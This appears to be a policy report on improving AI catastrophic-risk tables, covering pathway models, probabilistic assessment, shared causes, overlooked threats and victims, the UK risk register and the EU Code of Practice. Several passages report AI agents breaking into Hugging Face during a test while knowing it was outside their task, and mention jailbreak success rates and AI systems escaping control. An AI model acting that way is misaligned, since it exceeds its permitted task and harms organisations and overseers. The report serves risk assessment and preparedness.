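Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That explains why a collapse might be global but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. To the objection that nobody could track so many small effects, Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real, so researchers should build monitoring systems and simulations. This is reasonable, but Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, and without them nobody can tell whether a society is close to collapse or merely worse off. The accumulative route is therefore a good reason to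 look for links between rows of the table, but it doesn't yet provide a basis for estimating likelihood.

Kasirzadeh recommends defending against the decisive route with central control of advanced AI development, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. Against the accumulative route, separate bodies would each watch one sector and share their data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

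*Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a 2018 paper by Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, argues that research on existential risk concentrates too much on hazards, the direct causes of disaster. Damage also depends on vulnerability and on *exposure*, the ways a hazard can reach a society's weak points. In row B, the hazard is the attack. The vulnerabilities include hospitals without generators and a shortage of spare transformers, and the exposure includes the number of people who depend on the part of the grid that attackers can reach. A government that could not stop any attacks might still halve the deaths by dividing the grid into sections that fail separately.

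Such measures are easy to miss in a table with threats in its rows, because each vulnerability is only a small part of any one row. If the table has a column listing the main vulnerabilities, readers can search it for the ones that recur.

### What row C needs

Row C already has a measure and a threshold, but an analyst can't assess a slow decline without knowing how fast it is happening and what it leads to. A fuller version might look like this, again with invented figures:

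| What the row needs | Entry for row C |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of adults who tell an annual survey that officials count votes honestly |
| Baseline and trend | 70%, falling by 2 points a year |
| Threshold | 40%, for at least ten years |
| Period | Twenty years, with a likelihood for each block of five |
| Pathway | AI makes false claims of fraud cheaper to produce; more voters see and believe them; losing candidates find more support when they reject a result |
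| AI's share of the decline | Between 0 and 1 point a year |
| Effect on other rows | Deaths in row B rise from 5,000 to 6,000, because fewer people follow instructions |
| Warning level | Trust below 60%, or a fall of 5 points in one year |
| Owner | The elections regulator |

The trend is hard to establish early. The fall in trust could accelerate if each year's decline makes the next round of false claims easier to believe. At a steady two points a year, trust takes 15 years to reach 40%. If the yearly fall starts at two points and grows by a quarter each year, it takes about seven. After two years, trust has fallen 4 points in the first case and 4.5 in the second, and a survey of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about 3 points, can't distinguish the two. By the time it can, the country has lost several of the years in which it might have acted. This is a reason to use larger surveys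 and to set warning levels well before the threshold.

Any estimate of AI's share of the decline is mostly guesswork, so the table should give a wide range. An analyst could compare the pace of the decline before and after AI-generated content became common, but economic conditions and the behaviour of politicians will have changed too. Experiments can measure whether one fake video changes viewers' minds that day, but they provide little evidence about the effect of ten years of such videos.

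### From hazard to harm, step by step

The pathway cell in row C squeezes a whole causal argument into one line. A pathway model sets that argument out as a chain of steps, so that readers can question each one separately. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws a chain for each of six risks, starting from a hazard that leads to an event and then to a consequence. The chain for gradual loss of control goes roughly like this:

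1. Developers build AI systems that can do many kinds of work. This is the hazard.
2. Businesses adopt the systems widely.
3. AI displaces people from jobs that pay a living wage. This is the event.
4. People can't afford basic necessities and lose their autonomy. This is the consequence.

Chin points out that it is hard to intervene at the first step because most people want general-purpose AI. Measures therefore have to come later, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs. The link between steps 3 and 4 is open to challenge, because losing a job leads to poverty only if nothing replaces the wage. A government that taxed the profits from AI and paid everyone an income could break that link. Kasirzadeh's scenario assumes that political constraints and corporate resistance to taxes prevent this. Even with a good income, citizens might have less influence over a state that no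 longer needed their work or taxes.

Chin cites the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 as a precedent. One very large sell order set off selling by high-speed trading algorithms, and US shares lost almost $1 trillion in value before rebounding, all in less than half an hour. Traders had spent years automating the market before the crash. It is good evidence that slow adoption can end in sudden failure, but because prices recovered so quickly, it is poor evidence that the failure would last.

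Chin acknowledges that each of these models covers a single scenario and that none includes probabilities or severities. A defence that breaks the chain in the diagram may leave other routes to the same harm open.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Nuclear engineers quantify such chains by estimating the probability of each sequence of failures that could damage a reactor's core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns this method into a workbook for assessing AI systems.

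Assessors start with a structured list of a system's features and surroundings: what it can do, what it knows, what it can access and which parts of society it could affect. They take each item in turn and ask what harm would become possible if that item were as strong as it could plausibly be while everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from competence, such as a model that is very good at finding security flaws, as well as harm from incompetence, such as a model that overlooks a side effect of its plan. Then they trace a pathway with six elements. For row B it might look like this:

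| Element | Row B |
|---|---|
| Source | The model's knowledge of cyber security |
| First hazard | The model finds a flaw in grid control software |
| Intermediate steps | Attackers enter the network and send false commands to substations |
| Propagation | Failures spread because many substations use the same software |
| Final hazard | The regional grid shuts down |
| Where the harm occurs | Infrastructure, and then people's health |

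Assessors can work forwards from the model or backwards from the blackout. Working backwards is a useful check because it may reveal a cause that they missed when working forwards. Propagation is a separate element so that assessors have to ask whether a harm will spread, accumulate or grow along the way.

Next come the likelihoods, which assessors estimate step by step. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. With invented figures that match row B:

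P(model can do it) × P(serious attack, if it can) × P(success, if attacked) = 80% × 50% × 20% = 8%

Assessors can use evidence to judge individual steps. For example, if testers got past a model's safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors can use that figure as partial evidence for one step, after considering how closely the test resembled a real attack. They place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, from above 1 in 10 to below 1 in a trillion, and choose one of six severity levels. A fixed table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

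Team members make their estimates separately, then compare reasoning where they disagree and record the highest estimate that still seems justified. The summary for each group of features shows the highest risk level among its scenarios, so that averaging doesn't hide a dangerous pathway. But this rule doesn't suit cumulative harm well. Twenty independent pathways with a 1% chance each give an 18% chance that at least one happens, yet the summary shows the same level as for a single pathway. The workbook also includes a second chart that counts the scenarios at each level, which is a better starting point for anyone worried about many small risks.

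### One cause behind two rows

Rows A and B look unrelated, since one is about biology and the other about electricity. But suppose thieves might steal an AI company's most capable model, strip out its safeguards and sell it. There is a 10% chance of this within five years, and it would make both threats more likely. All the figures are invented:

| | Chance | Row A: pandemic | Row B: grid attack | Both |
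|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves steal the model | 10% | 2.1% | 26% | 0.55% |
| They don't | 90% | 0.1% | 6% | 0.006% |
| Overall | 100% | 0.3% | 8% | 0.06% |

The overall figures for the two rows are the same as before, so a reader of the original table would not notice any difference. The last column assumes that the two threats have only the theft in common. If the rows were independent, the chance of both would be 0.3% × 8%, or 0.024%. The shared cause makes that chance two and a half times as high.

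The two disasters could kill more people together than separately, because a hospital without electricity can't treat pandemic patients. Suppose that when both happen within the five years, they kill a million extra people on average, counting cases in which they happen years apart. With a 0.06% chance of both, the expected extra loss is 600 deaths. The original table has no cell for this loss, although it is larger than the 400 expected deaths in row B.

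Preventing the theft would reduce the probability in row A to 0.1% and in row B to 6%. That would prevent 20,000 expected deaths from the pandemic, 100 from the grid attack and another 540 from the combination. An official searching the table for ways to prevent pandemics might never think of improving the security of an AI company's servers.

The link also changes what people should conclude from events. If an AI-enabled grid attack happens, the chance that thieves have the model rises from 10% to about 33%, because attacks are much more likely when they have it. The chance of the pandemic then rises from 0.3% to 0.75%, even though there has been no biological event. The owner of row A should therefore hear about the grid attack.

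### What the methods cost, and where they rest on guesses

Looking for every link takes a lot of work. The UK register's 87 standalone risks form 3,741 pairs, and half an hour on each would take one person about a year. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a team with expertise in several fields, and acknowledge that a deep assessment may not be feasible for small organisations or urgent decisions. Assessors outside an AI company may also lack access to the model's design and test results. The workbook offers shallower versions for such cases, but these leave out most of the interactions.

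Assessors can use tests to estimate technical steps, such as how often a model finds a flaw in control software. For steps that involve society, they usually rely on structured expert judgement, because nobody can run a trial to learn, for example, how many people would ignore official advice during a blackout. Wisakanto and colleagues expect that different teams may not reproduce each other's figures exactly, and that estimates for unprecedented events will be very hard to validate. They also warn that assessors may stick too closely to the workbook's examples.

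Breaking a scenario into steps doesn't remove the uncertainty. If a pathway has five steps and each estimate could be off by a factor of two, the product could be off by a factor of 32 when all the errors point the same way. Independent errors partly cancel, so a typical error is closer to a factor of five. Assessors who share a background and have read the same papers are likely to err in the same direction.

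Shared causes are the least developed part. Wisakanto and colleagues name correlated failures across several AI systems as the most crucial gap in methods for handling uncertainty. They suggest Bayesian networks, which connect many events through conditional probabilities, as a promising way to model overlapping pathways. The stolen-model example is a very small Bayesian network, and its most important number, the chance of a pandemic if the model is stolen, has the least evidence behind it. If that chance is 1.1% instead of 2.1%, the benefit of preventing the theft falls by about half.

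To save effort, an analyst can skip most of the pairs and ask only the owners of the five or six rows with the largest expected losses what single change in the world would make their threat much worse. If two owners give the same answer, that cause probably deserves a calculation like the one above. Even if the numbers are poor, the analyst learns which owners should be talking to each other.

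## Check for missing threats, missing victims and missing information

An analyst who questions only the owners of existing rows will miss threats that have no row, because those threats have no owner. The three rows of the invented table leave out fraud, AI systems escaping human control and most of the other dangers that researchers have described, and a reader could study the table closely without noticing these omissions.

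People are bad at spotting such gaps. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram gave about 8% to "all other problems". A second group saw a version with several major branches removed, so their figure for "other" should have been about 47%, but it was only 14%. Experienced mechanics made a smaller version of the same mistake. Kaplan and Garrick's extra row for unlisted scenarios is therefore a good idea, but most people will enter too low a number in it unless they first search for what belongs there.

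### Compare the table with a wider catalogue

The easiest way to look for missing threats is to compare the table with the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. Slattery and colleagues did this for the frameworks they had collected and found that the median framework covers 8 subdomains, the narrowest 1 and the broadest 20.

| Most often covered | Share of frameworks | Least often covered | Share of frameworks |
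|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | AI welfare and rights | 3% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 60% | Multi-agent risks | 7% |
| Loss of privacy | 56% | Loss of a shared reality | 16% |
| Lack of robustness | 56% | Unequal performance across groups | 16% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 51% | Competitive dynamics | 21% |

Rows A and B of the invented table both belong under cyberattacks and weapons, and row C fits best under loss of a shared reality, so the table covers two subdomains. For each of the other 22, its author should either add a row or write down why not, so that later readers can disagree with the reason. For instance, the reason for leaving out unequal performance across groups might be that it is too unlikely to kill millions of people.

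Low coverage isn't always a fault. A 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues covers only multi-agent risks because that is its subject, and it is one of just five frameworks that cover them. High coverage doesn't prove that a table is complete, since a table with a row for cyberattacks could count as covering a subdomain that also includes chemical weapons, even if it leaves them out.

A bigger limitation is that the Repository contains only published risks. The search was in English and excluded documents about a single sector or kind of risk. A new danger described in one specialised paper would probably stay out until another author included it in a general framework.

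Multi-agent risks are an example of how long that can take. The MIT AI Risk Repository contained its first 56 frameworks at the end of 2024, according to the version history in its *Repository Update* (2025), and Slattery and colleagues coded none of them as covering these risks. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents exchanged messages during the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An analyst who had checked a table against the collection 19 months earlier would have found no framework that covered anything similar.

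Comparing tables also helps. The UK register includes severe space weather, which can damage satellites and power grids, but Willis and colleagues at RAND don't include it among their six hazards. They were responding to a law that asked about particular threats, so a hazard's absence from their report is not evidence that anyone judged it unimportant.

### Imagine threats that nobody has listed

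In horizon scanning, people collect early signs of change, such as odd research results or small incidents, and ask which could become serious. Some evidence suggests that it works. In 2009 a group led by the conservation scientist William Sutherland chose 15 little-known developments that might affect wildlife. A decade later, the group found that five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had had widespread effects, six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged. This is a respectable record, but the group was assessing its own choices, and counting successes doesn't identify the important developments it missed.

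Governments often add a risk to their registers only after something has gone wrong. The UK Government's 2026 register includes seven new risks. One of them, a cyber attack on water infrastructure, was added after reports of attacks on the water sector, just as "digital resilience failure" was added after the 2024 IT outage. These additions still matter because they may lead to more spending. Defence Online (2026), a trade publication, expects the new cyber entries to speed up investment in protecting infrastructure.

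Sometimes a table includes a threat but describes the wrong version of it. The UK had planned for a pandemic for years before COVID-19, but officials had based their reasonable worst-case scenario on influenza. They have since widened their approach to cover all five routes by which diseases spread, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026). Considering each route is a good way to imagine new threats because it starts from how a disease could spread instead of from the last outbreak.

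An analyst can do something similar for AI by combining the Repository's causal codes. Leaving out the mixed and unclear cases, its risks are distributed like this:

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Human, intentional | 2% | 18% |
| Human, unintentional | 3% | 4% |
| AI system, intentional | Under 2% | 5% |
| AI system, unintentional | 2% | 14% |

The rarest combination is an AI system that causes harm intentionally before deployment. The Hugging Face break-in arguably belongs there, since most of the agents ran on an unreleased model and knew the attack was outside their task. Someone looking at that cell in 2024 and asking what an AI system might do on purpose during testing could have thought of something like it, though this is easy to say in hindsight. Some cells are nearly empty because the combination makes little sense, but asking the question for all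 eight takes only an afternoon.

To estimate how many threats are still missing, an analyst can borrow a method that biologists use to count fish. Two teams list threats separately. Suppose the first lists 30, the second lists 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it found 60% of all threats, the total is:

24 ÷ 0.6 = 40

Together the teams have listed 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 threats, so about four are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because people who have read the same papers tend to think of the same threats and miss the same ones. Choosing teams with different backgrounds, such as grid engineers and AI researchers, is therefore worthwhile.

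### Ask who cannot appear as a victim

A table can list every threat but have no place to record some victims. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts about AI welfare, meaning the possibility that some AI systems could suffer or have interests that matter morally. But none of the ten kinds of harm on their severity scale could happen to an AI system. They told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate.

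Experts found it hard to rate harm to AI systems. The top level in the column used for these ratings is the complete abolition of rights for millions of people. AI systems have no legal rights now, so an expert who applied the wording literally could rate the present situation as a catastrophe. Several experts wrote that their ratings reflected confusion about the question, and some disagreed about who the victim was. One thought current systems very probably have no welfare to harm, but expected people to make bad decisions because they believed otherwise. Another put the chance that AI systems can suffer at around one in a million, but thought that if they can, the suffering could be far worse than all factory farming to date.

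Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main figures and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. This was the right decision, but their statement that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with mitigations, still includes AI welfare. It would be safer to cite the result for the other 23. A future study could split AI welfare into two rows, one for people mistreating AI systems that can suffer and one for people wrongly treating AI systems as though they could.

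The Delphi scale rates endangering a species as level 3 environmental damage and extinction as level 4, but it doesn't measure the suffering of individual animals. Suppose AI software that controls ventilation fails on hundreds of farms and 10 million hens suffocate. At $5 a hen, the table records $50 million of property damage, which is level 3, but not the hens' suffering. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercount harm to animals. People disagree about how much such harm matters, but a column for the number of animals affected would let readers decide for themselves.

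The time limit excludes most future people. Suppose AI helps a dictator take permanent control of a country with 50 million inhabitants and 700,000 births a year. If the regime lasts 200 years, 140 million people will be born under it, nearly three times the number alive when it began. A table that counts only those affected within five years leaves out all but a few million of them. These people will exist and live under the regime, so an analyst can count them without accepting the disputed view that preventing someone's birth harms that person. Adding a column for how long the damage lasts would be enough to include them.

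National totals can also hide the people most at risk. The 5,000 deaths in row B amount to one in 10,000 people in a country of 50 million. Suppose 2,000 of those deaths are among 20,000 people who rely on electrical medical equipment at home. One in ten of them would die, more than 1,600 times the rate for everyone else. Backup batteries at $2,000 each would cost $40 million for the whole group, but an official who looks only at the national total might never consider them.

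The most vulnerable group depends on the threat. The Cabinet Office notes that someone may be vulnerable in a long power cut but not in another kind of emergency. The UK Government points out that tenants may be worse off than owners in a flood because they often can't install flood barriers or raise the power sockets. A "vulnerable groups" column with the same entry in every row would not show these differences.

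The people who fill in a table may also overlook victims who live far from them. Of the 211 Delphi experts with a recorded region, 79% were from North America or Europe, three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. A larger panel with the same regional mix would not fix this.

### Ask what was withheld

The UK's public register is the external version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. In 2023 the government based the register directly on that assessment for the first time. It now calls its approach "transparent by default", but says it does not publish or individually list some highly sensitive areas.

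Readers can't tell how much is missing from the 2026 chart. Its risks are numbered from 1 to 65 without a gap, and some are split into parts, such as 25a and 25b, which makes 73 labels for 87 standalone risks. The government groups sensitive risks under one label, which may explain the difference, but the chart doesn't show which labels cover several risks. The government could publish the number of withheld risks at each impact level without naming them. Readers would then know whether the published list of catastrophic risks was nearly complete or only half complete.

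Some secrecy is justified, because officials could make row B more likely by publishing which substations an attacker would need to disable. But outsiders who can see the details may find mistakes or suggest better defences. Suppose publication raises an attacker's chance of success from 20% to 24%. With a 40% chance of an attempt, the likelihood of row B rises from 8% to 9.6%, and its expected deaths rise from 400 to 480. Publication is still worthwhile if outside criticism leads to changes that cut the deaths in an attack by more than a sixth.

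A table can often publish a threat's consequences and approximate likelihood while keeping the specific weaknesses secret. Hospitals, for example, need to know how long a blackout could last, but not which substation would fail first.

Secrecy can also erode public trust. A parliamentary committee, quoted in the UK government's reply, accepted that the government must avoid causing alarm or helping adversaries, but warned that the lack of public detail in the National Security Strategy, particularly about China, risked eroding trust. Readers may also suspect that officials are hiding something embarrassing. BusinessGreen's *Government accused of 'suppressing' report warning of catastrophic climate risks* reports that Caroline Lucas, a former leader of the Green Party, accused ministers of suppressing the original version of a report on climate risks. Whether or not she was right, readers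 can't tell from a gap alone whether information was withheld for security or political reasons.

A compromise is to let selected outsiders read the secret version. The UK government has brought in external experts to challenge its classified assessments, and the Cabinet Office describes review panels of scientists, each with an independent chair. Such panels can catch errors, but their members can't argue their case in public. Publishing a register doesn't always expose its errors either. Earlier public registers also centred their pandemic planning on influenza, and the UK still prepared for the wrong disease.

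### Count the harm that AI prevents

A table of threats normally has no column for benefits, so it can make a technology look worse than it is. *Net risk* is the harm a technology adds minus the harm it prevents. For example, Willis and colleagues say that human activity makes pandemics more likely, but that scientific discoveries and new technology improve people's ability to manage them, which could make them less severe.

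Take again the pandemic that kills 10 million people, with a five-year likelihood of 2% without AI and 2.2% with it. Suppose AI also speeds up vaccine development enough to prevent 15% of the deaths, whatever caused the outbreak. The expected deaths are:

Without AI: 2% × 10 million = 200,000

With AI: 2.2% × 8.5 million = 187,000

AI makes the pandemic more likely but reduces expected deaths by 13,000. The result depends on the vaccine estimate. If faster vaccines prevented less than about 9% of the deaths, AI would increase expected deaths.

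Net risk is useful for judging a technology as a whole, but it can hide better choices. If a government could keep AI tools for designing vaccines and block the ones that help people make pathogens, the expected deaths would fall to 2% × 8.5 million, or 170,000. An official who saw only the net figure might conclude that AI was already reducing pandemic risk and do nothing. The table should show the added harm, the prevented harm and the net figure separately.

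Claims about benefits need the same evidence as claims about threats. A company that sells an AI system has a reason to be optimistic about how many lives the system will save. "AI will cure diseases" is as vague as "AI will cause pandemics", and an analyst should ask for a specific scenario, a probability and a date in both cases. The gains and losses may also fall on different people, so some people may have grounds to object even if the total is favourable.

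### Date every estimate and say when to revise it

The Delphi experts gave their final answers in November 2025, and Saeri and colleagues published them in June 2026, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. One expert had written that AI tools advanced enough to create their own goals didn't exist yet, except perhaps in private testing, and that companies probably wouldn't release them. Most of the agents in the break-in ran on a private model, but keeping it private didn't protect Hugging Face. Another expert had worried more about many AI agents coordinating than about a single powerful system. Events in 2026 made the second expert's view look stronger, but the published averages still weight both experts as they did in 2025.

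The study estimated about a 17% chance that AI systems pursuing their own goals would cause a catastrophe by September 2030, without new safeguards. Someone who uses that figure in December 2026 should make two adjustments. The first is for time. Fifteen of the 60 months have passed without such a catastrophe, so at a constant rate the chance for the remaining 45 months is about 13%. The second is for the evidence from the break-in. If the analyst thinks an incident like it was twice as likely in a world heading for this kind of catastrophe as in one that isn't, the odds double from 13:87 to 26:87, which is a chance of about 23%. An analyst who thinks the incident was equally likely in both worlds would stay at 13%.

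Few of the AI frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed describe how they will be revised. The UK Government updates its register "at appropriate intervals", which leaves readers unsure whether a figure is current. The MIT AI Risk Repository does better by numbering and dating its versions, but its announcement of the December 2025 version gives a total of over 1,700 risks near the top and an older total of over 1,600 in the standard description further down.

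A revision rule for the invented table could require the following:

- The owner reviews each row every six months, and a row that misses its review is marked "out of date".
- Certain events trigger a review within 30 days, such as AI agents breaking into another organisation's systems.
- Good news also triggers a review, for example when the grid operator finishes replacing vulnerable software. Otherwise, the figures will tend only to rise.
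- The table keeps the old figure, its date and the reason for the change.

The reason for a change in score matters because a score can change when the danger has not. For example, better analysis raised the UK's 2026 impact score for water infrastructure failure, but a reader who saw only the higher score might think the infrastructure had got worse.

Some triggers can come from the experts' reasoning. One Delphi expert expected that by 2030 AI models would reliably complete software tasks that take a human engineer 40 to 80 hours, and based a warning about cyberattacks on that forecast. If models reach that level earlier, the owner of row B should review the row before the next scheduled date.

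It is best to decide in advance how much a piece of evidence would change an estimate, because the result is then harder to explain away. Before a laboratory test of beginners with AI help, for example, the owner of row A might commit in writing to raising the likelihood from 0.3% to 1% if the beginners succeed and lowering it to 0.2% if they don't.

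## Use the table to make policy

Governments can't buy a smaller threat directly. They buy vaccines, transformers or inspectors' time, so an official with a budget needs a second list, of options, showing what each one costs and how much of the risk it removes. Suppose the official responsible for rows A and B of the invented table has three options, again with invented figures:

| Option | Row | Cost | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
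|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine factories on standby | A (pandemic) | $3 billion | 450 | $6.7 million |
| Spare transformers | B (grid attack) | $1 billion | 200 | $5 million |
| Dividing the grid into sections | B (grid attack) | $1 billion | 80, with the transformers in place | $12.5 million |

The ranking of the two threats is the same at every budget, but the best purchase changes. With $1 billion, the official should buy transformers, which address row B. Row A has 75 times as many expected deaths, but the vaccine factories cost $3 billion, and a third of that buys no vaccine. With $2 billion, the official should buy both grid options, which together prevent 280 deaths. With $3 billion, the official should buy only the factories, which prevent 450. An official who always chose the lowest cost per death prevented would buy the transformers first and then have too little left for the factories.

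The two options' costs per death prevented are also close enough for a small error to matter. If row A's likelihood were 0.4% instead of 0.3%, the factories would prevent 600 deaths and cost as much per death prevented as the transformers. Nobody can tell 0.3% from 0.4% for an event that has never happened, so the official might reasonably choose on other grounds, such as which option would be ready sooner.

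Budgets often have little connection to risk tables. The OECD's *Country case study* on the United States reports that DHS lacks a robust way to turn risk assessments into priorities and budgets. Action tends to follow senior leaders' attention, and an official told the OECD that leaders may avoid taking on a risk unless they get extra money, since they could be blamed for failure. Assessments can also arrive too late. A pilot project with RAND took three to four years to produce ten papers on emerging risks. Putting at least one costed option beside each row would help a little, because people in a budget meeting would then have something specific to approve or reject.

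### The UK's top-ranked risk before Covid-19

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, UK risk assessments consistently described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the country. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* quotes a briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018. The briefing put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year and the deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 expected deaths a year. That is an overestimate, because 3% is the chance of any pandemic and 750,000 is the toll of a very bad one, but even a tenth of that figure would justify a lot of preparation.

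The ranking was sound, but the scenarios behind it had a large gap:

| Assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 had killed about 235,000 people in the UK by the end of 2023, so it fitted neither column. The health department had based the second scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 and, in 2019, assumed that basic contact tracing would contain the disease. SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown that another coronavirus outbreak was possible, so the UK Covid-19 Inquiry disagreed with the several witnesses who called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

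Some of this is hindsight. Experts in other Western countries also put influenza first, and the Inquiry accepts that it is still the greatest pandemic risk. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the assessments, said it did not realistically have the staff for several pandemic scenarios. But one extra scenario, for a new disease that spreads as easily as influenza, would have made officials ask whether the country could test and trace at scale, even if they hadn't predicted the particular virus.

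The influenza scenario also left out countermeasures because their effect would depend on the virus. That is a legitimate way to score a risk, but planners came to treat the deaths as unavoidable and prepared to cope with them rather than prevent them. Hancock called this a failure of doctrine. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed, but thought it sensible to also have a plan for when prevention fails. Nobody had planned a lockdown, so nobody had assessed its side effects. The economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown.

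The Inquiry wants officials to work in two directions, first from the risk to the capabilities the country needs, then from the capabilities it has back to the size of the risk. If a new tracing system would halve the deaths in a pandemic, the impact figure should fall once the system works and rise again if a later government closes it. A table that always shows the impact without mitigation would not show ministers that building the system reduced the risk or that closing it would increase the risk again.

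A review by the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that officials not set priorities mainly by likelihood, because they can't assess it with confidence for every risk. The Inquiry agreed. This is good advice for choosing which scenarios to study, but it doesn't work well for dividing a budget. If two disasters would be equally bad and cost the same to prevent, an official should start with the likelier one. A low likelihood score also didn't cause the UK's failure, since pandemic influenza scored high on both scales.

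The UK government has made many changes since then. In January 2025 it reported that it had set up a single Cabinet committee for resilience and brought more outside challenge into its risk assessment. By July 2025, it said, each catastrophic risk had an operational plan with indicative thresholds for the Cabinet Office to take charge. It had scheduled a national pandemic exercise for that autumn and planned to review how to show variations on each scenario more prominently. It had also started developing a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering that would consider the country's ability to respond alongside the impact. The pilot is probably the closest of these plans to what the Inquiry asked for. The Inquiry's main recommendation was to stop relying on single worst-case scenarios, but the public register of July 2026 still scores one such scenario for each risk.

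### Responding to an AI catastrophe

In RAND's table of mitigation measures, Willis and colleagues mark response and recovery as "not applicable" for AI because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. Their reasoning has some merit, since planners preparing for a flood know they need boats, but nobody knows what equipment an AI catastrophe would require. And if AI systems took permanent control of governments, there might be no one left who could carry out a plan.

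The reason is weaker for many other AI catastrophes, because the uncertainty is mostly about the cause, and many emergency measures depend only on the damage. The same table lists food and medical stockpiles as a response to nuclear war, and faster development of medical countermeasures as a response to pandemics. Willis and colleagues expect AI to amplify both dangers, but survivors of a nuclear war would need the same food whether or not AI had helped to start it.

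An AI system that is still running during the emergency is harder to plan for. A backup generator helps in any blackout, unless the system can switch it off over the internet. Planners should therefore ask whether each measure would still work if something were trying to defeat it. Paper records, hand-operated valves and a generator with no network connection would probably still work, while an ambulance service that depends on cloud software probably would not.

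Some responses are specific to AI. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) recommends that AI companies help to update the US government's playbooks for cyber incidents, that officials and companies hold regular joint exercises, and that somebody review each serious incident afterwards. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that this preparation would be useful. The agents cooperated in a new way, but the necessary response was fairly ordinary: stop the test, cut off the agents' access and warn the companies affected. OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious network activity but advised that the test could continue. They might not have done so if they had had a written rule for when to stop.

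Measures that help whatever the cause of a disaster are also worth more than they appear in a table of AI-enabled threats. Suppose storms and equipment failures have a 10% chance within five years of causing a blackout as deadly as row B's. The spare transformers would then prevent another 250 expected deaths, and their cost per death prevented would fall from $5 million to about $2.2 million. The value of the vaccine factories rises even more. If the chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, whatever its cause, is 2.2% instead of the 0.3% in row A, the factories would prevent 3,300 expected deaths at about $900,000 each. That would make them the better buy, and an official with only $1 billion would have a good reason to ask for the other $2 billion needed for the factories.

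### The strategy that Congress required

Congress asked for a plan that doesn't depend on the cause in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the same law that led to RAND's assessment. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, DHS must add an annex to each of the federal government's joint operational plans, with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe. Planners have to assume that:

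- several kinds of infrastructure have failed at once;
- state and local governments are largely unable to function;
- the armed forces are too busy with a conflict to give significant help.

These assumptions would suit a severe version of row B quite well, and they cover much of what RAND's table leaves out for AI.

The law requires FEMA to test the strategy in an exercise within a year of the annex, and DHS to report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But it sets no deadline for the annex, so neither period begins until DHS adds the annex. Almost four years after the law passed, DHS and FEMA do not appear to have published an annex or the results of an exercise, though they may have done some of this work privately.

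The U.S. Code required a first report to Congress assessing the risks within a year of December 2022, and requires another every ten years. RAND published its assessment in 2024. Updating every ten years is frequent enough for supervolcanoes, but an AI entry can be out of date within months.

The federal government's role in disasters may also shrink. WSKG's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026) reports that a presidential council wants to give states more responsibility and raise the damage threshold for federal aid by more than 50%. The council estimates that 29% of the disasters declared between 2012 and 2025 would not have met the new threshold. A disaster on the scale of row B would still easily meet it, and FEMA might have more time for catastrophes if it handled fewer small floods. But many state emergency officials say they already lack the money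 and staff to prepare, and the strategy Congress asked for is meant for when the states can't cope.

### The EU's test for each model

The European Union has developers make a decision about each model, without ranking threats across society. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. It asks developers to take roughly these steps:

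1. *Identify the risks.* The developer lists dangers that the model could pose to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and decides which are systemic, meaning that they come from the model's advanced capabilities and could do harm on a large scale. Four are always on the list: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
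2. *Analyse them.* The developer writes scenarios for each systemic risk, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. *Set tiers.* For each risk, the developer defines measurable levels, mainly in terms of what a model can do. At least one level must be higher than the model has reached.
4. *Decide.* The developer compares the results with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for errors and later changes. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer must not go ahead until it is, which could mean adding safeguards, limiting access or withdrawing the model.

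For row A, one tier might be "the model can guide a biology student through every step of making a known virus". A developer whose model came close to that tier would need safeguards good enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. Each systemic risk has to be acceptable on its own, so a good result in cyber security can't make up for a dangerous one in biology. A ranking doesn't require this, and officials who work down from the top may never reach the twentieth threat.

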